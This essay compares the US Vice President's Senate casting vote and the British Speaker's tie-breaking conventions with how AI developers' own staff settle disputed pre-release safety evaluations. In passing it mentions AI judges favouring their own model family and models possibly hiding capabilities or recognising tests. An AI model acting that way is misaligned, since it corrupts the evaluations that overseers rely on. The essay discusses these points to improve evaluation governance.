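# Tie-breaking votes by people with a stake: the US Vice President's casting vote and AI evaluators who work for the developer

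## What a tie-breaker does, and where ties arise in AI evaluation

A tie-breaker is a person or body that decides a question when the other judges are evenly split. Many legislatures give this role to their presiding officer, who holds a casting vote that can be used only when the other votes are tied. Companies that build artificial intelligence face a looser version of this problem. Before a company releases a new model, its staff judge how dangerous the model could be, and sometimes the evidence conflicts. Someone then has to decide, and that person often works for the company.

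Legislatures differ widely in how much freedom they give a tie-breaker. On 1 July 2025 the US Senate divided 50 to 50 on H.R. 1, a budget bill. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2025) records that the Vice President voted Yea and that the bill passed. The Vice President, JD Vance, belonged to the administration that wanted the bill, and he could vote as he pleased.

On 3 April 2019 the British House of Commons split 310 to 310 on a proposal by Hilary Benn, a Labour member, to take control of parliamentary time for another round of votes on Brexit options. It was the first tie in a major Commons vote since 1993, according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank. The Speaker, John Bercow, voted No. In remarks that Parallel Parliament's *Lord McLoughlin* (2019) reproduces from the official record, he cited two reasons that would apply to a tie on any subject: earlier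 practice, and a general rule that the House should decide nothing important without a real majority.

Vance had a stake in the result, meaning he had something to gain or lose by it. So does a senior employee who settles a disputed finding about the employer's model. The two chambers suggest two ways to handle such a stake. One is to let the person choose and answer for the choice, and the other is to fix the direction of the choice beforehand. Which approach suits AI evaluation is an open question, and answering it requires a few definitions.

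### Casting votes and default outcomes

An ordinary member votes along with everyone else, and that vote can create a tie or break one. The holder of a casting vote votes only if the others tie. In the Commons, the Chair must then decide the question, according to UK Parliament's *Equality of votes*. The Vice President may leave a Senate tie unbroken, in which case the default outcome applies and the motion fails.

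The default determines when a tie-breaker needs to act. One evening in April 2025, a Senate resolution against President Donald Trump's global tariffs failed, 49 to 49, while two of its supporters were absent. The administration wanted that result, so it didn't need Vice President Vance's vote. The majority leader, John Thune, then moved to stop the tariffs' opponents from bringing the resolution back, and that vote tied as well. Under the default, Thune's motion would have failed, which would have hurt the administration, so Vance travelled to the Capitol and broke the tie, as reported in CNN's *Vice President Vance casts tie-breaking Senate vote to kill bipartisan effort*.

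In a discretionary tie-break, such as Vance's, the tie-breaker votes by personal judgement of the question. In a constrained tie-break, such as Bercow's, a rule or convention fixes the direction of the vote in advance. An observer who knows the convention can therefore predict a constrained vote without knowing whom it will help. A Speaker applied roughly this test in 1974, after reports that the Chair had voted for the Government. He told members that the Chair would have opposed the same amendments had the Government proposed them (Hansard, *HC Deb 12 July 1974 vol 876 c1741*, 1974).

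### Five kinds of stake

People who evaluate AI can have five kinds of stake: pay and employment, shares, loyalty to a side, authorship of the work under review, and similarity to what they are judging. Each kind biases decisions in a different way, so a remedy for one may not work for another.

Pay and employment are the most obvious stakes. An employee whose finding delays a release costs the employer money and may worry about promotion, even if no manager mentions it. Outside evaluators can have a similar stake when the developer pays their fee or controls their access to the model. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, draw on earlier work about "structural capture", in which researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure feel implicit pressure, even without censorship, to avoid findings that might endanger their future access.

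Shares differ from a salary because their value depends on how well the company does and the holder may keep them after leaving. A former employee who joins an auditing firm no longer receives the salary but may still profit from a favourable audit if they kept their shares. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and audit roles in either direction. One reason to want both is that a cooling-off period does little about shares somebody still owns, while disclosure at least lets others see them.

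The Vice President's stake is loyalty to a side. Vance had no salary at stake in H.R. 1, but his party's programme depended on it. An AI evaluator's loyalty may be to a team or the company, or it may rest on a conviction that the developer is more careful than its rivals and that delay would only help them. An evaluator who believes this can sincerely lean towards release. Loyalty is also hard to disclose because it leaves no record comparable to that of a shareholding.

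People have a stake in their own work. An engineer who trained a model may blame a bad result on the test, while the person who wrote the test may trust it too much, so this stake can push a verdict in either direction. Someone who has drafted a report calling the risk low will also find it awkward to discover in the last week that it is higher.

An AI model used as a judge draws no salary, but its likeness to the model it judges can bias it. Models used as judges can show self-preference, a tendency to rate their own output, or that of their model family, higher than its quality warrants. A related model may also miss an error for the same reason that the first one made it. Anthropic already gives its own model, Claude, a reviewing role in official practice. Its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section for Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from misalignment, that is, from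 models that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

These stakes exist, but it is harder to establish how much they matter in practice. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, count conflicts of interest among the main difficulties when AI companies assess their own models. Brundage and colleagues argue from the poor record of other industries that have let companies assess themselves. That record is a fair ground for suspicion, but it does not show how far any particular evaluator's verdict has moved.

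### How a developer evaluates a model before release

A developer first publishes a policy that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and states what it will do if a model reaches them. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched each capability level with safeguards, and the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. It also promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this history and notes that Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. OpenAI calls its equivalent the Preparedness Framework.

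Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model in two configurations with stricter and looser safeguards, gives two examples of how thresholds are worded. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons of these kinds. Evaluators can't directly measure whether a model could "functionally replace" an expert, so they have to infer it from several kinds of evidence.

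Some of that evidence comes from capability tests, in which staff give the model many tasks and score the results. In cybersecurity, Anthropic used test suites such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. More evidence comes from expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model or find a jailbreak, a way past its safeguards. Outsiders sometimes test the model too. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic reports that METR's findings agreed with the company's own view that the risk from automated AI research was low.

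Staff then write up the evidence. A system card accompanies a release, while a risk report is a longer argument about the danger from a company's models as a whole. OpenAI wants to go further, towards safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes them as a standard to build towards, because it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

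The draft should then receive some criticism. Anthropic's risk report lists ways its argument could fail, including that models may have stronger hidden capabilities, or recognise tests as tests more often, than the company believes. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for external review of such reports. Anthropic says its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request such a review and approve the reviewers since April 2026. Finally, executives decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards.

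### What counts as a tie in a laboratory

Almost nothing in this process involves counting votes, so exact ties are rare. Three situations take their place.

Specialists who have seen the same results can disagree about whether a model crosses a threshold, as some Anthropic employees did when the company surveyed them about Claude Opus 4.6.

Tests can give conflicting results, as in a small example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. In conversations of several turns, the model handled the subject of biological weapons better than its predecessor but handled surveillance and influence operations worse. Whether it had become safer overall depends on how much weight each subject deserves, which can't be determined from the scores.

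A result may also be too close to a threshold to settle the question. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, and it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous model of its class. Three weeks later the company judged that Opus 5.5 also fell short, partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept the older model below the threshold. Anthropic was using an uncertain judgement about one model to help judge the next, much as a Speaker's vote becomes a precedent.

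OpenAI faced a similar problem with its model Astra and resolved it with further tests. It first announced that Astra might reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. After the tests, the company concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that this designation requires stronger safeguards. More evidence can resolve a near-tie, but collecting it takes time, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to stop once the answer is convenient.

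The default outcome matters as much here as in the Senate, and whoever writes it into a policy settles many future ties in advance. Suppose the evidence on a model is evenly balanced. If the policy requires stronger safeguards unless staff can make a rule-out, a finding that the model does not reach the dangerous level, the safeguards are applied. If it requires them only once staff have shown that the model does reach that level, the model is released without them.

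Ties are harder to identify in AI evaluation than in the Senate. A Senate roll call lists every senator by name, so anyone can count the votes, and the Vice President has no say in whether they come out equal. In a laboratory, somebody must first judge that the evidence is balanced. Suppose nine reviewers place a model below a biological threshold and three place it above, and those three are the only virologists. Despite the nine-to-three count, a sensible manager might call the evidence even or side with the virologists.

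So a tie-breaker with a stake can influence the result twice, first by deciding whether the evidence is balanced and then by breaking the tie. If the evidence leans against release, the manager can call it balanced and then use discretion. If a Speaker's rule would decide balanced cases in favour of caution, the manager can call the evidence clear so that the rule doesn't apply. Developers can also affect which evidence is available. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. A convention like the Speaker's would need a trigger that the tie-breaker does not control, such as a set number of dissenting reviewers or a margin around the threshold that the company wrote down before testing began.

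### Judging one's own cause

Under an old principle of law, nobody should be a judge in their own cause. A judge with a stake in a case ordinarily recuses themselves, and another judge takes it. But if every available judge has a stake, one of them may decide the case, because otherwise nobody could. Lawyers call this exception necessity. The US Supreme Court relied on it in 1980 in a dispute over the pay of federal judges, in which every federal judge had a stake.

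Necessity explains why an interested judge may sit, but not how that judge should decide. The House of Commons has a convention for this. Its Speaker cannot hand a tie to a neutral colleague, because every other member has a side. In law the Speaker's discretion is "absolute", as one Speaker reminded members in Hansard's *HC Deb 11 November 1976 vol 919 cc659-63* (1976). But convention removes most of that choice. Where he can, he votes so that the decision is not final, to avoid any suspicion of partiality.

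AI developers can also plead necessity, and part of the plea is sound. Evaluation takes scarce skill and deep access, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many of the relevant details should remain confidential. But a developer helps to create the necessity when it keeps outside evaluators out and then argues that only its own staff know enough to decide. Unlike the Supreme Court in 1980, it can increase the supply of judges with less of a stake by giving outsiders access. OpenAI took a step in that direction in November 2026 with embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, including METR, and its terms cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

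## The Vice President's vote in the US Senate

The US Constitution makes the Vice President the presiding officer of the Senate, with "no Vote, unless they be equally divided". It sets no other condition, so the Vice President may break a tie on any subject and for any reason, even when the result affects their own party or career. Roy Brownell, a lawyer who has written several studies of the vice presidency, notes in the Heritage Foundation's *The Vice President as Presiding Officer Clause* that the Senate has never added a limit of its own.

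### Objections in 1787 and a defence in 1788

A committee of the Constitutional Convention proposed the vice-presidency and its tie-breaking vote on 4 September 1787, less than two weeks before the convention ended. The delegates mainly wanted somebody ready to replace a President who died or resigned, and presiding over the Senate gave that person something to do in the meantime. New York's constitution of 1777 offered a model, since it had the lieutenant governor preside over the state senate and gave him "a casting voice" when the members were evenly split.

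Several delegates thought the arrangement let the executive into the legislature. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts said the framers "might as well put the President himself as head of the legislature" (Hatfield, Ritchie and colleagues, *Vice Presidents of the United States*, 1997). George Mason of Virginia complained that "it mixed too much" the two kinds of power. Roger Sherman of Connecticut replied that a Vice President without the Senate "would be without employment", according to an older Heritage Foundation guide to the clause, *Vice President as Presiding Officer*. Sherman's reply explains why the Vice President needed a job but not why the job should include a vote. Gerry refused to sign the Constitution but later became Vice President and broke nine ties.

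Better reasons for giving the casting vote to the Vice President rather than a senator came while the states were deciding whether to ratify the Constitution. Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist* No. 68 that a casting vote would let the Senate always reach a decision. He added that if a senator presided and voted only on ties, his state would have one regular vote instead of two. Governor Johnston of North Carolina also warned of the opposite problem, that a senator who kept his ordinary vote and broke ties would sometimes vote twice.

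North Carolina's convention argued about the clause for two days. On 24 July 1788 a delegate named Caldwell asked how Congress could hold all legislative power if an outsider could vote in the Senate. Archibald Maclaine answered that every deliberative body had a casting vote. Others were not satisfied and said it would have been more proper to give the vote to the President.

The next day a delegate offered a fuller defence. He said the Senate existed to balance states that distrusted one another, and that the commercial rivalry between the Eastern and Southern states might well produce ties on important questions. Somebody would then have to decide "as impartially as possible". He thought no officer could be more impartial than the Vice President, who "represents no one state in particular, but all the states", whereas a senator would favour his own state.

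Editions disagree about who said this. The University of Chicago Press' *Debate in North Carolina Ratifying Convention* attributes the speech to Maclaine, with his name in square brackets to mark it as an editor's addition. ConSource, an online library of constitutional documents, attributes the same words to William R. Davie. Davie is more likely, because the speaker was trying to explain the Philadelphia delegates' thinking and Davie, unlike Maclaine, had been one of them.

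### How party tickets changed the office

The speaker, whoever he was, considered only bias from loyalty to a state. The original way of choosing a Vice President gave him some reason for confidence. Each presidential elector voted for two people, at least one of them from another state. The candidate with the most votes became President and the runner-up became Vice President, so the Vice President would have support beyond one state and would owe the President nothing.

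In 1796 this produced a President and Vice President from opposing parties, John Adams and Thomas Jefferson (Nix, 2017, *9 Things You Should Know About the Vice Presidency*). For four years the President's main opponent had the deciding vote on any tie in the Senate, and he broke three.

Parties soon began running two candidates together. In 1800 Jefferson and his running mate, Aaron Burr, received the same number of electoral votes, and the House of Representatives went through 35 ballots without choosing between them. The Twelfth Amendment, in force by the election of 1804, had electors vote separately for President and Vice President, so a party could elect both without causing such a tie. A Vice President then normally entered office as the President's political partner.

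Nobody revised the casting vote when it passed to someone with a party. Its defenders had justified the power by the holder's impartiality. Their argument about states remained true, but it did not address party loyalty, which now mattered most.

No one has legal authority over how the Vice President votes on a tie, and that is still true today. Point of Order's *More on Mike Pence and the Speech or Debate Clause* summarises an article in which Brownell argued that the President cannot dismiss the Vice President, who can and sometimes does act against the President's wishes. Douglas Kmiec, a former ambassador, goes further in *Failure to Act*, describing an officer with dual loyalties who is meant to show some independence. But since the middle of the twentieth century Presidents have given Vice Presidents more and more executive work, and Kmiec acknowledges that Presidents expect them to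 act as emissaries when the Senate ties.

### Why only a vote in favour changes the result

A tied question fails in the Senate, so the Vice President's vote changes the result only if it is a Yea. A Vice President who opposes the question can vote Nay, declare it lost or be absent, with the same result. The R Street Institute's *The Vice President's Tie-Breaking Votes* gives the wording for the first two.

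This means an administration can lose a vote because the Vice President is absent. In 1925 Vice President Charles Dawes, assured that there would be no vote that day, went back to his hotel for a nap. The Senate then voted on a Cabinet nominee. Leaders held the vote open while someone woke Dawes and brought him back, but by then a senator had switched sides, and the nomination failed 39 to 41, according to Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress.

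The rule also weakens Hamilton's first argument. An ordinary bill fails on a tie, so the Senate reaches a decision without a tie-breaker. The Vice President's vote allows an evenly split Senate to pass the bill. Hamilton's argument is stronger when the Senate has to organise itself. In 1881, 2001 and 2021 the parties held equal numbers of seats, and the Vice President's vote in effect settled which party controlled the chamber.

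Maclaine had understood the asymmetry in 1788, when he told Caldwell that the vote was no "check which impedes or arrests" and would serve only to keep government moving. That is true of a vote on a bill, but senators also vote on motions to block action, and a Yea on one of those does impede. JD Vance's tariff vote in April 2025 carried such a motion. On 14 January 2026 the Senate split 50 to 50 on a point of order against a resolution to withdraw US forces from unauthorised hostilities in or against Venezuela, and Vance voted for the point of order. In both cases senators were trying to limit the President's use of a power, and the President's running mate stopped them, which is close to what Mason had feared.

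In *The VP and the Power of Tie Breaking*, Friedman uses a simple model to test whether a vote limited to ties is worth much less than a senator's. The model assumes that, leaving out one senator, a motion is equally likely to fail by one vote, tie or pass by one vote, each with probability *p*. It also assumes that the tie-breaker is equally likely to vote either way.

A senator who wants the motion to pass can turn a one-vote defeat into a tie. The tie-breaker then passes it half the time, so this adds *p*/2 to the motion's chance of passing. The senator can also turn a tie into a win, which matters only in the half of cases where the tie-breaker would have let the motion fail. That adds another *p*/2, for a total of *p*.

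A tie-breaker who wants the same motion to pass makes it pass whenever the full Senate ties. If such ties also occur with a chance of about *p*, the tie-breaker has as much influence on the result as the senator, because an ordinary vote also makes a difference only when the count is very close. The model leaves out everything else senators do, such as writing bills and sitting on committees. It suggests that restricting the Vice President to ties reduces how often the vote appears in the record more than it reduces the vote's power.

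### Votes where the stake was visible

John Adams cast the first tie-breaking vote on 18 July 1789. The Senate was considering a bill to create a Department of Foreign Affairs, and some senators wanted to strike out words implying that the President alone could remove the department's head. The Senate split 9 to 9. Adams voted to keep the words, which favored a stronger presidency. He was next in line for that office and hoped to win it.

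Adams's vote on the President's power to remove officials did not change the result, because the motion to strike would have failed on a tie anyway. It did put him publicly on one side of the question, and historians often credit him with settling it. Some senators already resented his part in their business. When Adams signed Senate documents as Vice President, Senator William Maclay told him that "we know you not as Vice President within this House". Adams became more restrained towards the end of his first term, facing a threatened resolution to restrict what he could say in debate.

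John C. Calhoun had a more personal stake when the Senate considered President Andrew Jackson's choice of Martin Van Buren as minister to Britain in January 1832. Calhoun was Jackson's Vice President but had fallen out with him, and Van Buren was Calhoun's rival to succeed Jackson. Calhoun broke one tie by voting to delay the nomination and another by voting against it. The U.S. Senate's *Officially Recorded Occasions When Vice Presidents Have Voted to Break Tie Votes* lists votes by him on 13 and 25 January.

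The second vote was unnecessary, since a tied nomination fails. It was also arranged, with just enough of Calhoun's supporters abstaining to produce a tie and give him the chance to reject Van Buren in person. A Senate tie is easy to verify, but the tie-breaker's supporters can sometimes create one. The vote did Calhoun little good. Jackson chose Van Buren as his running mate in that year's election, and Van Buren replaced Calhoun as Vice President and later became President.

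Vance's votes in 2025 mattered more to the outcome, because all of them were Yeas. On 24 January the Senate split 50 to 50 on Pete Hegseth, President Donald Trump's nominee for Secretary of Defense, after three Republicans voted against him. Vance's vote confirmed Hegseth. The Washington Examiner's *Vance casts second tiebreaking vote to kill Trump tariffs rebuke* reports that Vance had also played a large part in rounding up senators' votes for the administration's nominees, including Hegseth.

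Senators treat it as normal for a Vice President with a stake in the outcome to break a tie, although a judge with a stake in a case would have to leave it. The Senate's history helps explain why senators accept this. WGBH's *Pence Becomes First VP To Break Senate Tie Over Cabinet Nomination* (2017) describes breaking a tie for the President and the party as one of the few ways a Vice President can matter in the Senate. Party leaders plan around that vote.

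On 1 July 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance broke a 50–50 tie in the Senate to pass the tax and spending act, having already broken two ties that day on amendments. Republicans held 53 seats, but Susan Collins, Thom Tillis and Rand Paul voted against the bill with every Democrat and both independents, as Ballotpedia's *Vice President J.D. Vance casts fifth tie-breaking vote* (2025) reports. Vance's vote meant the party could lose three of its senators, rather than two, and still pass the bill. For the party that holds the White House, the practical threshold for passing a bill of this kind is therefore 50 senators instead of 51. This affects bargaining well before any vote, since a third dissenter can no longer defeat the bill.

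### Votes against a President or a home state

In 1811, Vice President George Clinton broke a Senate tie by voting against renewing the Bank of the United States' expiring charter, which President James Madison wanted to renew. Clinton was concerned that the Constitution gave Congress no clear authority to charter a bank. Constitutional Law Reporter quotes his explanation that "Government is not to be strengthened by an assumption of doubtful powers".

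Clinton's vote against the Bank was partly an act of independence. But he had wanted the presidency in 1808 and resented losing his party's support to Madison, whose inauguration he did not attend, according to the Miller Center's *George Clinton*. Many in their party had also long considered the Bank unconstitutional. Clinton's principle, his grudge and his party's older doctrine all gave him reasons to vote as he did, and nobody can now say which of them decided his vote. A vote against one's superior is weak evidence of impartiality if the voter also dislikes the superior.

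Clinton's vote was decisive if the Senate was voting on a motion to strike out part of the bill, because a tie would have left that part in. If the Senate was voting on the bill itself, the tie had already defeated it.

George Dallas of Pennsylvania faced a harder choice in 1846. President James K. Polk and the South wanted lower tariffs, while Pennsylvania's manufacturers depended on high ones to keep out foreign competition. Dallas agreed with the manufacturers. On 28 July the Senate split 27 to 27 on moving Polk's tariff bill forward, and Dallas voted in favor. His vote did change the result, because the motion would have failed on a tie.

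Hatfield (1997), in *George Mifflin Dallas*, writes that Dallas "chose party over constituency" and so gave up his political future. WITF's *A vice president from Pennsylvania* (2024) recounts that his support in the state collapsed and he failed to win the Democratic nomination for President in 1848. Besides the tariff, his aggressive views on Oregon and the Mexican War hurt him elsewhere, according to KidzSearch's *George M. Dallas*, an encyclopedia entry for schoolchildren.

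According to the same entry, Dallas explained at the time that he had found support for the bill in every region and that the House had passed it by a large majority. This is close to what the North Carolina speaker had hoped for in 1788, a Vice President who considered the whole country rather than just his own state. But the vote also served his party and his President, and Dallas had reasons to please both because he wanted the presidency himself. He overcame the bias toward his home state that the framers worried about, but it would be hard to prove that a bias toward his party and President, which they had overlooked, did not help him do so.

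### How often Vice Presidents break ties, and for whom

As of 21 January 2026, 38 Vice Presidents had cast 309 tie-breaking votes, according to Ballotpedia's *Tie-breaking votes cast by vice presidents in the Senate*. Kamala Harris cast the most, with 33, followed by John C. Calhoun with 31 and John Adams with 29. JD Vance had cast eight. Twelve Vice Presidents, including Joe Biden, never broke a tie.

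In 1997 Hatfield and his co-authors counted 233 tie-breaking votes by Vice Presidents, including 28 by Calhoun. The Senate's historians have since found more in the old journals, and they warn that their list may still be incomplete.

More than half of the 233 tie-breaking votes came before 1850, when the Senate was small. The recent rise is due to a rule change and narrow margins. Ending debate on a nomination used to take 60 votes, so a tie could rarely decide one, but the Senate lowered that requirement to a simple majority for most nominations in 2013 and for the Supreme Court in 2017. The Senate was divided 50 to 50 for two years of Harris's term, and many of her votes were on nominees, sometimes two on the same person.

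How often a Vice President votes against the President or party is harder to establish. In his essay for the Heritage Foundation, Brownell writes that such votes were "not uncommon" in the nineteenth century and that modern Vice Presidents have voted in line with their administration's policy, but he gives no percentage for either. Mike Pence, Harris and Vance cast 54 of the 309 tie-breaking votes since 1789, and they voted Yea every time. The last Vice President to break a tie with a Nay was George H. W. Bush, in 1986.

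Any count of dissenting votes would also miss some dissent. A tied measure fails, so a modern Vice President who disagreed with a bill could let the tie stand, and no vote would appear on the list. A loyal Vice President can do the same when the administration wants a measure to fail. The record of votes cast is therefore a much better guide to what Vice Presidents pushed through than to what they were content to see fail.

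### When the President is on trial

The Constitution removes the Vice President from the chair in one case where the stake would be extreme. If the Senate tries a President after impeachment by the House, a conviction makes the Vice President the new President. The Chief Justice presides instead. (A Vice President who is serving as acting President also leaves the chair, but that rule keeps one person from doing both jobs at once.)

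The Constitution excludes the Vice President from presiding over a President's impeachment trial, but that exclusion does not mention the casting vote. The Constitution explicitly gives that vote to the Vice President and gives none to the Chief Justice. Chief Justice Salmon P. Chase nonetheless broke two ties at President Andrew Johnson's trial in 1868 and declined to vote on a third. Senators disputed his authority but did not overturn his votes, and the R Street Institute's *Can the vice president vote in a presidential impeachment trial* treats their acceptance as a precedent that rests on the Senate's power to make its own rules.

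On that reading, the Chief Justice has the first chance to break a tie. If he declines, the Senate remains equally divided, and the Vice President could in theory vote. No Senate has had to rule on this. The Vice President would need to vote only to carry a motion, such as one to call a witness, because a tied motion fails at a trial as at any other time.

Johnson's trial in 1868 also exposed a gap in the rule, which excluded only the Vice President. Johnson had become President when Abraham Lincoln died, so the office of Vice President was vacant. Benjamin Wade was next in line under the law of the time because he was the Senate's president pro tempore, the senator who presides in the Vice President's absence. He kept his seat as one of the judges and voted to convict, though a conviction would have made him President.

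The clause mentions only the trial of a President, and lawyers still debate whether a Vice President could preside at their own trial. It also does not mention elections. If no candidate for Vice President wins a majority of electors, the Senate chooses between the top two, and it is unclear whether a sitting Vice President who is one of them could preside and break a tie. Past Vice Presidents have voted on matters in which they had a stake, including whether the Senate should uphold their own rulings from the chair and whether it should ask the executive branch for information.

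### Why an openly partisan vote is tolerable

Few people now defend the casting vote on the ground that the Vice President is impartial. The most important reason it is accepted may be that it only breaks ties, so even a biased Vice President cannot overrule a majority of the voting senators. A bill also needs the approval of the House and the President's signature.

The public count also helps because a U.S. Senate roll call shows that the vote was tied and who broke the tie. It protects better against a false count than against a contrived tie, such as the one Calhoun's friends created by abstaining, although they had to abstain in public.

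A known allegiance also helps others judge how much weight to give a vote. People knew Vance's side before he voted for Hegseth, so they didn't take his vote as independent evidence that Hegseth was fit for the job. This openness doesn't reduce the bias, but it keeps people from mistaking a partisan vote for an expert opinion. An employee who settles a disputed finding about the employer's AI model, by contrast, may present the result as a neutral judgement.

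Elections are a weaker safeguard than they seem. Voters choose the President and Vice President together, so they cannot remove one for a bad tie-break and keep the other. A Vice President who plans to retire has no election to fear. The clearest case of punishment is Dallas, who suffered at home for setting aside his state's interest, which is what the defenders of the office had wanted a Vice President to do. Accountability to voters gives a tie-breaker a reason to please them, which on some questions is not the same as being fair.

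It also matters whether anyone can undo the decision. A later Congress can repeal a tax act, but a federal judge normally serves for life. *The Constitutional Argument Against the Vice President Casting Tie-Breaking Votes*, an essay in the *Cardozo Law Review*, accepts that the text contains no exception and still proposes a practical limit for judges. Part of the case concerns the separation of powers. The President picks the nominee, the Senate is supposed to act as a check, and a tie means that the Senate has not produced a majority in favour. If the President's running mate supplies the missing vote, the executive has helped to approve its own choice. The opposing argument is that the clause applies whenever the Senate is "equally divided" and makes no distinction between a judge and a tax bill. Practice has followed the text. Pence broke a tie to confirm an appeals court judge in 2018,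 the first such vote for a judicial nominee, and Harris did the same for several trial judges in 2023.

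## Speakers who vote by convention

Unlike the Vice President, the Speaker of the British House of Commons follows a custom when breaking a tie. Thomas Erskine May, whose 1844 manual of parliamentary procedure is still the standard guide, recorded that Speakers avoid making the decision final where they can.

That custom did not cover cases where the House had finished its discussion and either vote would settle the matter. John Evelyn Denison, Speaker from 1857 to 1872, had to work out how to vote in such a case.

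### How Denison's votes became a rule

On 19 June 1861 the Commons held its final vote, the third reading, on a bill to abolish church rates, a local tax for the upkeep of parish churches (Hansard's *Commons Sitting of 19 June 1861*). The vote tied, and the Speaker, Denison, defeated the bill with his casting vote. Its sponsor, Sir John Trelawny, later told members that the bill had failed "on a point of etiquette" rather than on its merits, according to Hansard's *House Of Commons*.

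Denison gave his fullest explanation on 24 July 1867. Henry Fawcett, the member for Brighton, had moved that Trinity College Dublin should not reserve its fellowships and foundation scholarships for members of the established Anglican Church. The House split 108 to 108. As Hansard's *Commons Chamber* records, Denison first noted that the motion was an abstract resolution and would not even form the basis of a law. But he said the principle was important and a majority's approval would give it much force. He therefore voted No, because he thought the House should approve it by a majority, "and not merely by the casting vote of its presiding Officer".

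Denison did not say whether he thought the college should open its fellowships. If he had voted Aye, the House would have declared an opinion that only half of the voting members held. His No left the House without a declared opinion, which accurately reflected the tie.

Later Speakers repeated this reasoning, though no law made it a rule, and the editors of May's manual collected their explanations and drew principles from them. The 25th edition lists three, which Parliament of Australia's *The Speaker’s vote* also sets out. The Speaker should vote for further discussion where possible. Where it is not possible, the House should take no decision except by a majority. A casting vote on an amendment should leave the bill in its existing form.

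Denison also helped establish the last of these in 1862, when the Commons tied on whether to reject a House of Lords change to a bill and he supported the bill as the Commons had passed it. The Commons did not tie on such a question again until November 1976, when it did so three times in one evening. The Speaker followed Denison and told members that no occupant of the Chair could depart from so clear a ruling (Hansard).

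### One bill, several votes

At second reading, the House votes on a bill's general purpose. If the vote is tied, the Speaker votes Aye, because a No would kill the bill while an Aye sends it to a committee for detailed work. Andrew Scheer did this in his only casting vote as Speaker of Canada's House of Commons (House of Commons of Canada, *The Decision-Making Process*).

An opponent may instead try to postpone the second reading for several months, which Canadians call a hoist. In practice this defeats the bill, so the Speaker votes No. The Speaker should also vote No on a closure motion, which would end the debate.

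When a committee goes through a bill clause by clause, its chair follows the same convention. On 28 May 2025, a committee of British Columbia's legislature was examining a bill to speed up permits for renewable energy projects. Members tied 6 to 6 on an amendment to clause 15, and the Chair voted against it. They then tied 6 to 6 on clause 15 itself, and she voted for it. According to the official record (Legislative Assembly of British Columbia, 2025), she cast both votes to keep the bill in its existing form.

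At third reading the House has no further debate to hold. An Aye from the Speaker would make the bill law, or move it closer to becoming law, without a majority. Under Denison's principle, the Speaker therefore votes No after voting Aye at second reading to keep the bill alive, without having changed their opinion of it.

By convention, the Speaker also votes No on a motion of no confidence, because a government should fall only if a majority votes against it. On 4 September 1913, soon after an election, Australia's House of Representatives tied on an opposition no-confidence amendment to its reply to the speech that opens Parliament. Speaker Elliot Johnson, who belonged to the governing party, voted No and cited "abundant authority". He also argued that the new government had not yet had a chance to put its proposals before the House. A Speaker who wanted the government to fall might have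 weighed those circumstances differently, but the convention would still have called for a No.

### The Brexit tie of April 2019

Hilary Benn's proposal would have given members more time for debate on Monday 8 April by setting aside the rule that government business comes first (TheyWorkForYou, *House of Commons*, 2019). John Bercow voted against it, which seems at first to breach the convention. If a Speaker should always vote for further discussion, Bercow arguably should have voted Aye.

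But the principle concerns further discussion of the question on which the House has tied, so it does not oblige a Speaker to support every request for more debating time. The Australian Speaker Harry Jenkins made a similar distinction on 15 June 2011, when members tied on whether to let a colleague speak for longer. He voted No and noted that this would not prevent further discussion.

The House had finished debating Benn's amendment, so the principle about majorities applied. Bercow relied on it, saying that it was not for him to "create a majority which does not otherwise exist" (LBC's *MPs Reject Plan For More Indicative Brexit Votes After John Bercow Breaks Tie* (2019)). The principle about amendments also favoured a No, if it covers motions as well as bills. His No was therefore the more conventional vote, although a Speaker who wanted more Brexit votes could have made a respectable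 case for an Aye.

### Speakers who judge their own rulings

A Speaker's stake is most direct when members challenge the Speaker's own decision. On 30 November 2000, Australia's House of Representatives tied on a motion of dissent from a ruling by its Speaker, Neil Andrew. He told members that the motion lacked a majority and that he would not give a casting vote, though he believed his ruling was correct. Members had complained that the bells calling them to vote rang for one minute instead of four. Andrew said this might have caused confusion and he would put the question again.

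The convention would have allowed him to vote No, since no majority wanted to overturn the ruling. By declining, he avoided the appearance of voting for himself, but the effect was the same, because a motion without a majority fails. The second vote did more to remove him from the decision, because it returned the question to the members, including any who had missed the first vote. He could do this only because someone had made a mistake with the bells.

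A Canadian Speaker once resolved a similar tie in his own favour. The motion was to sustain his ruling, so a tie would normally have meant that the House had not sustained it. He declined to vote and announced that the ruling stood because the House had not rejected it. Nobody objected, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *The Speaker of the House*. Canada abolished appeals against Speakers' rulings in 1965, so such ties no longer arise there.

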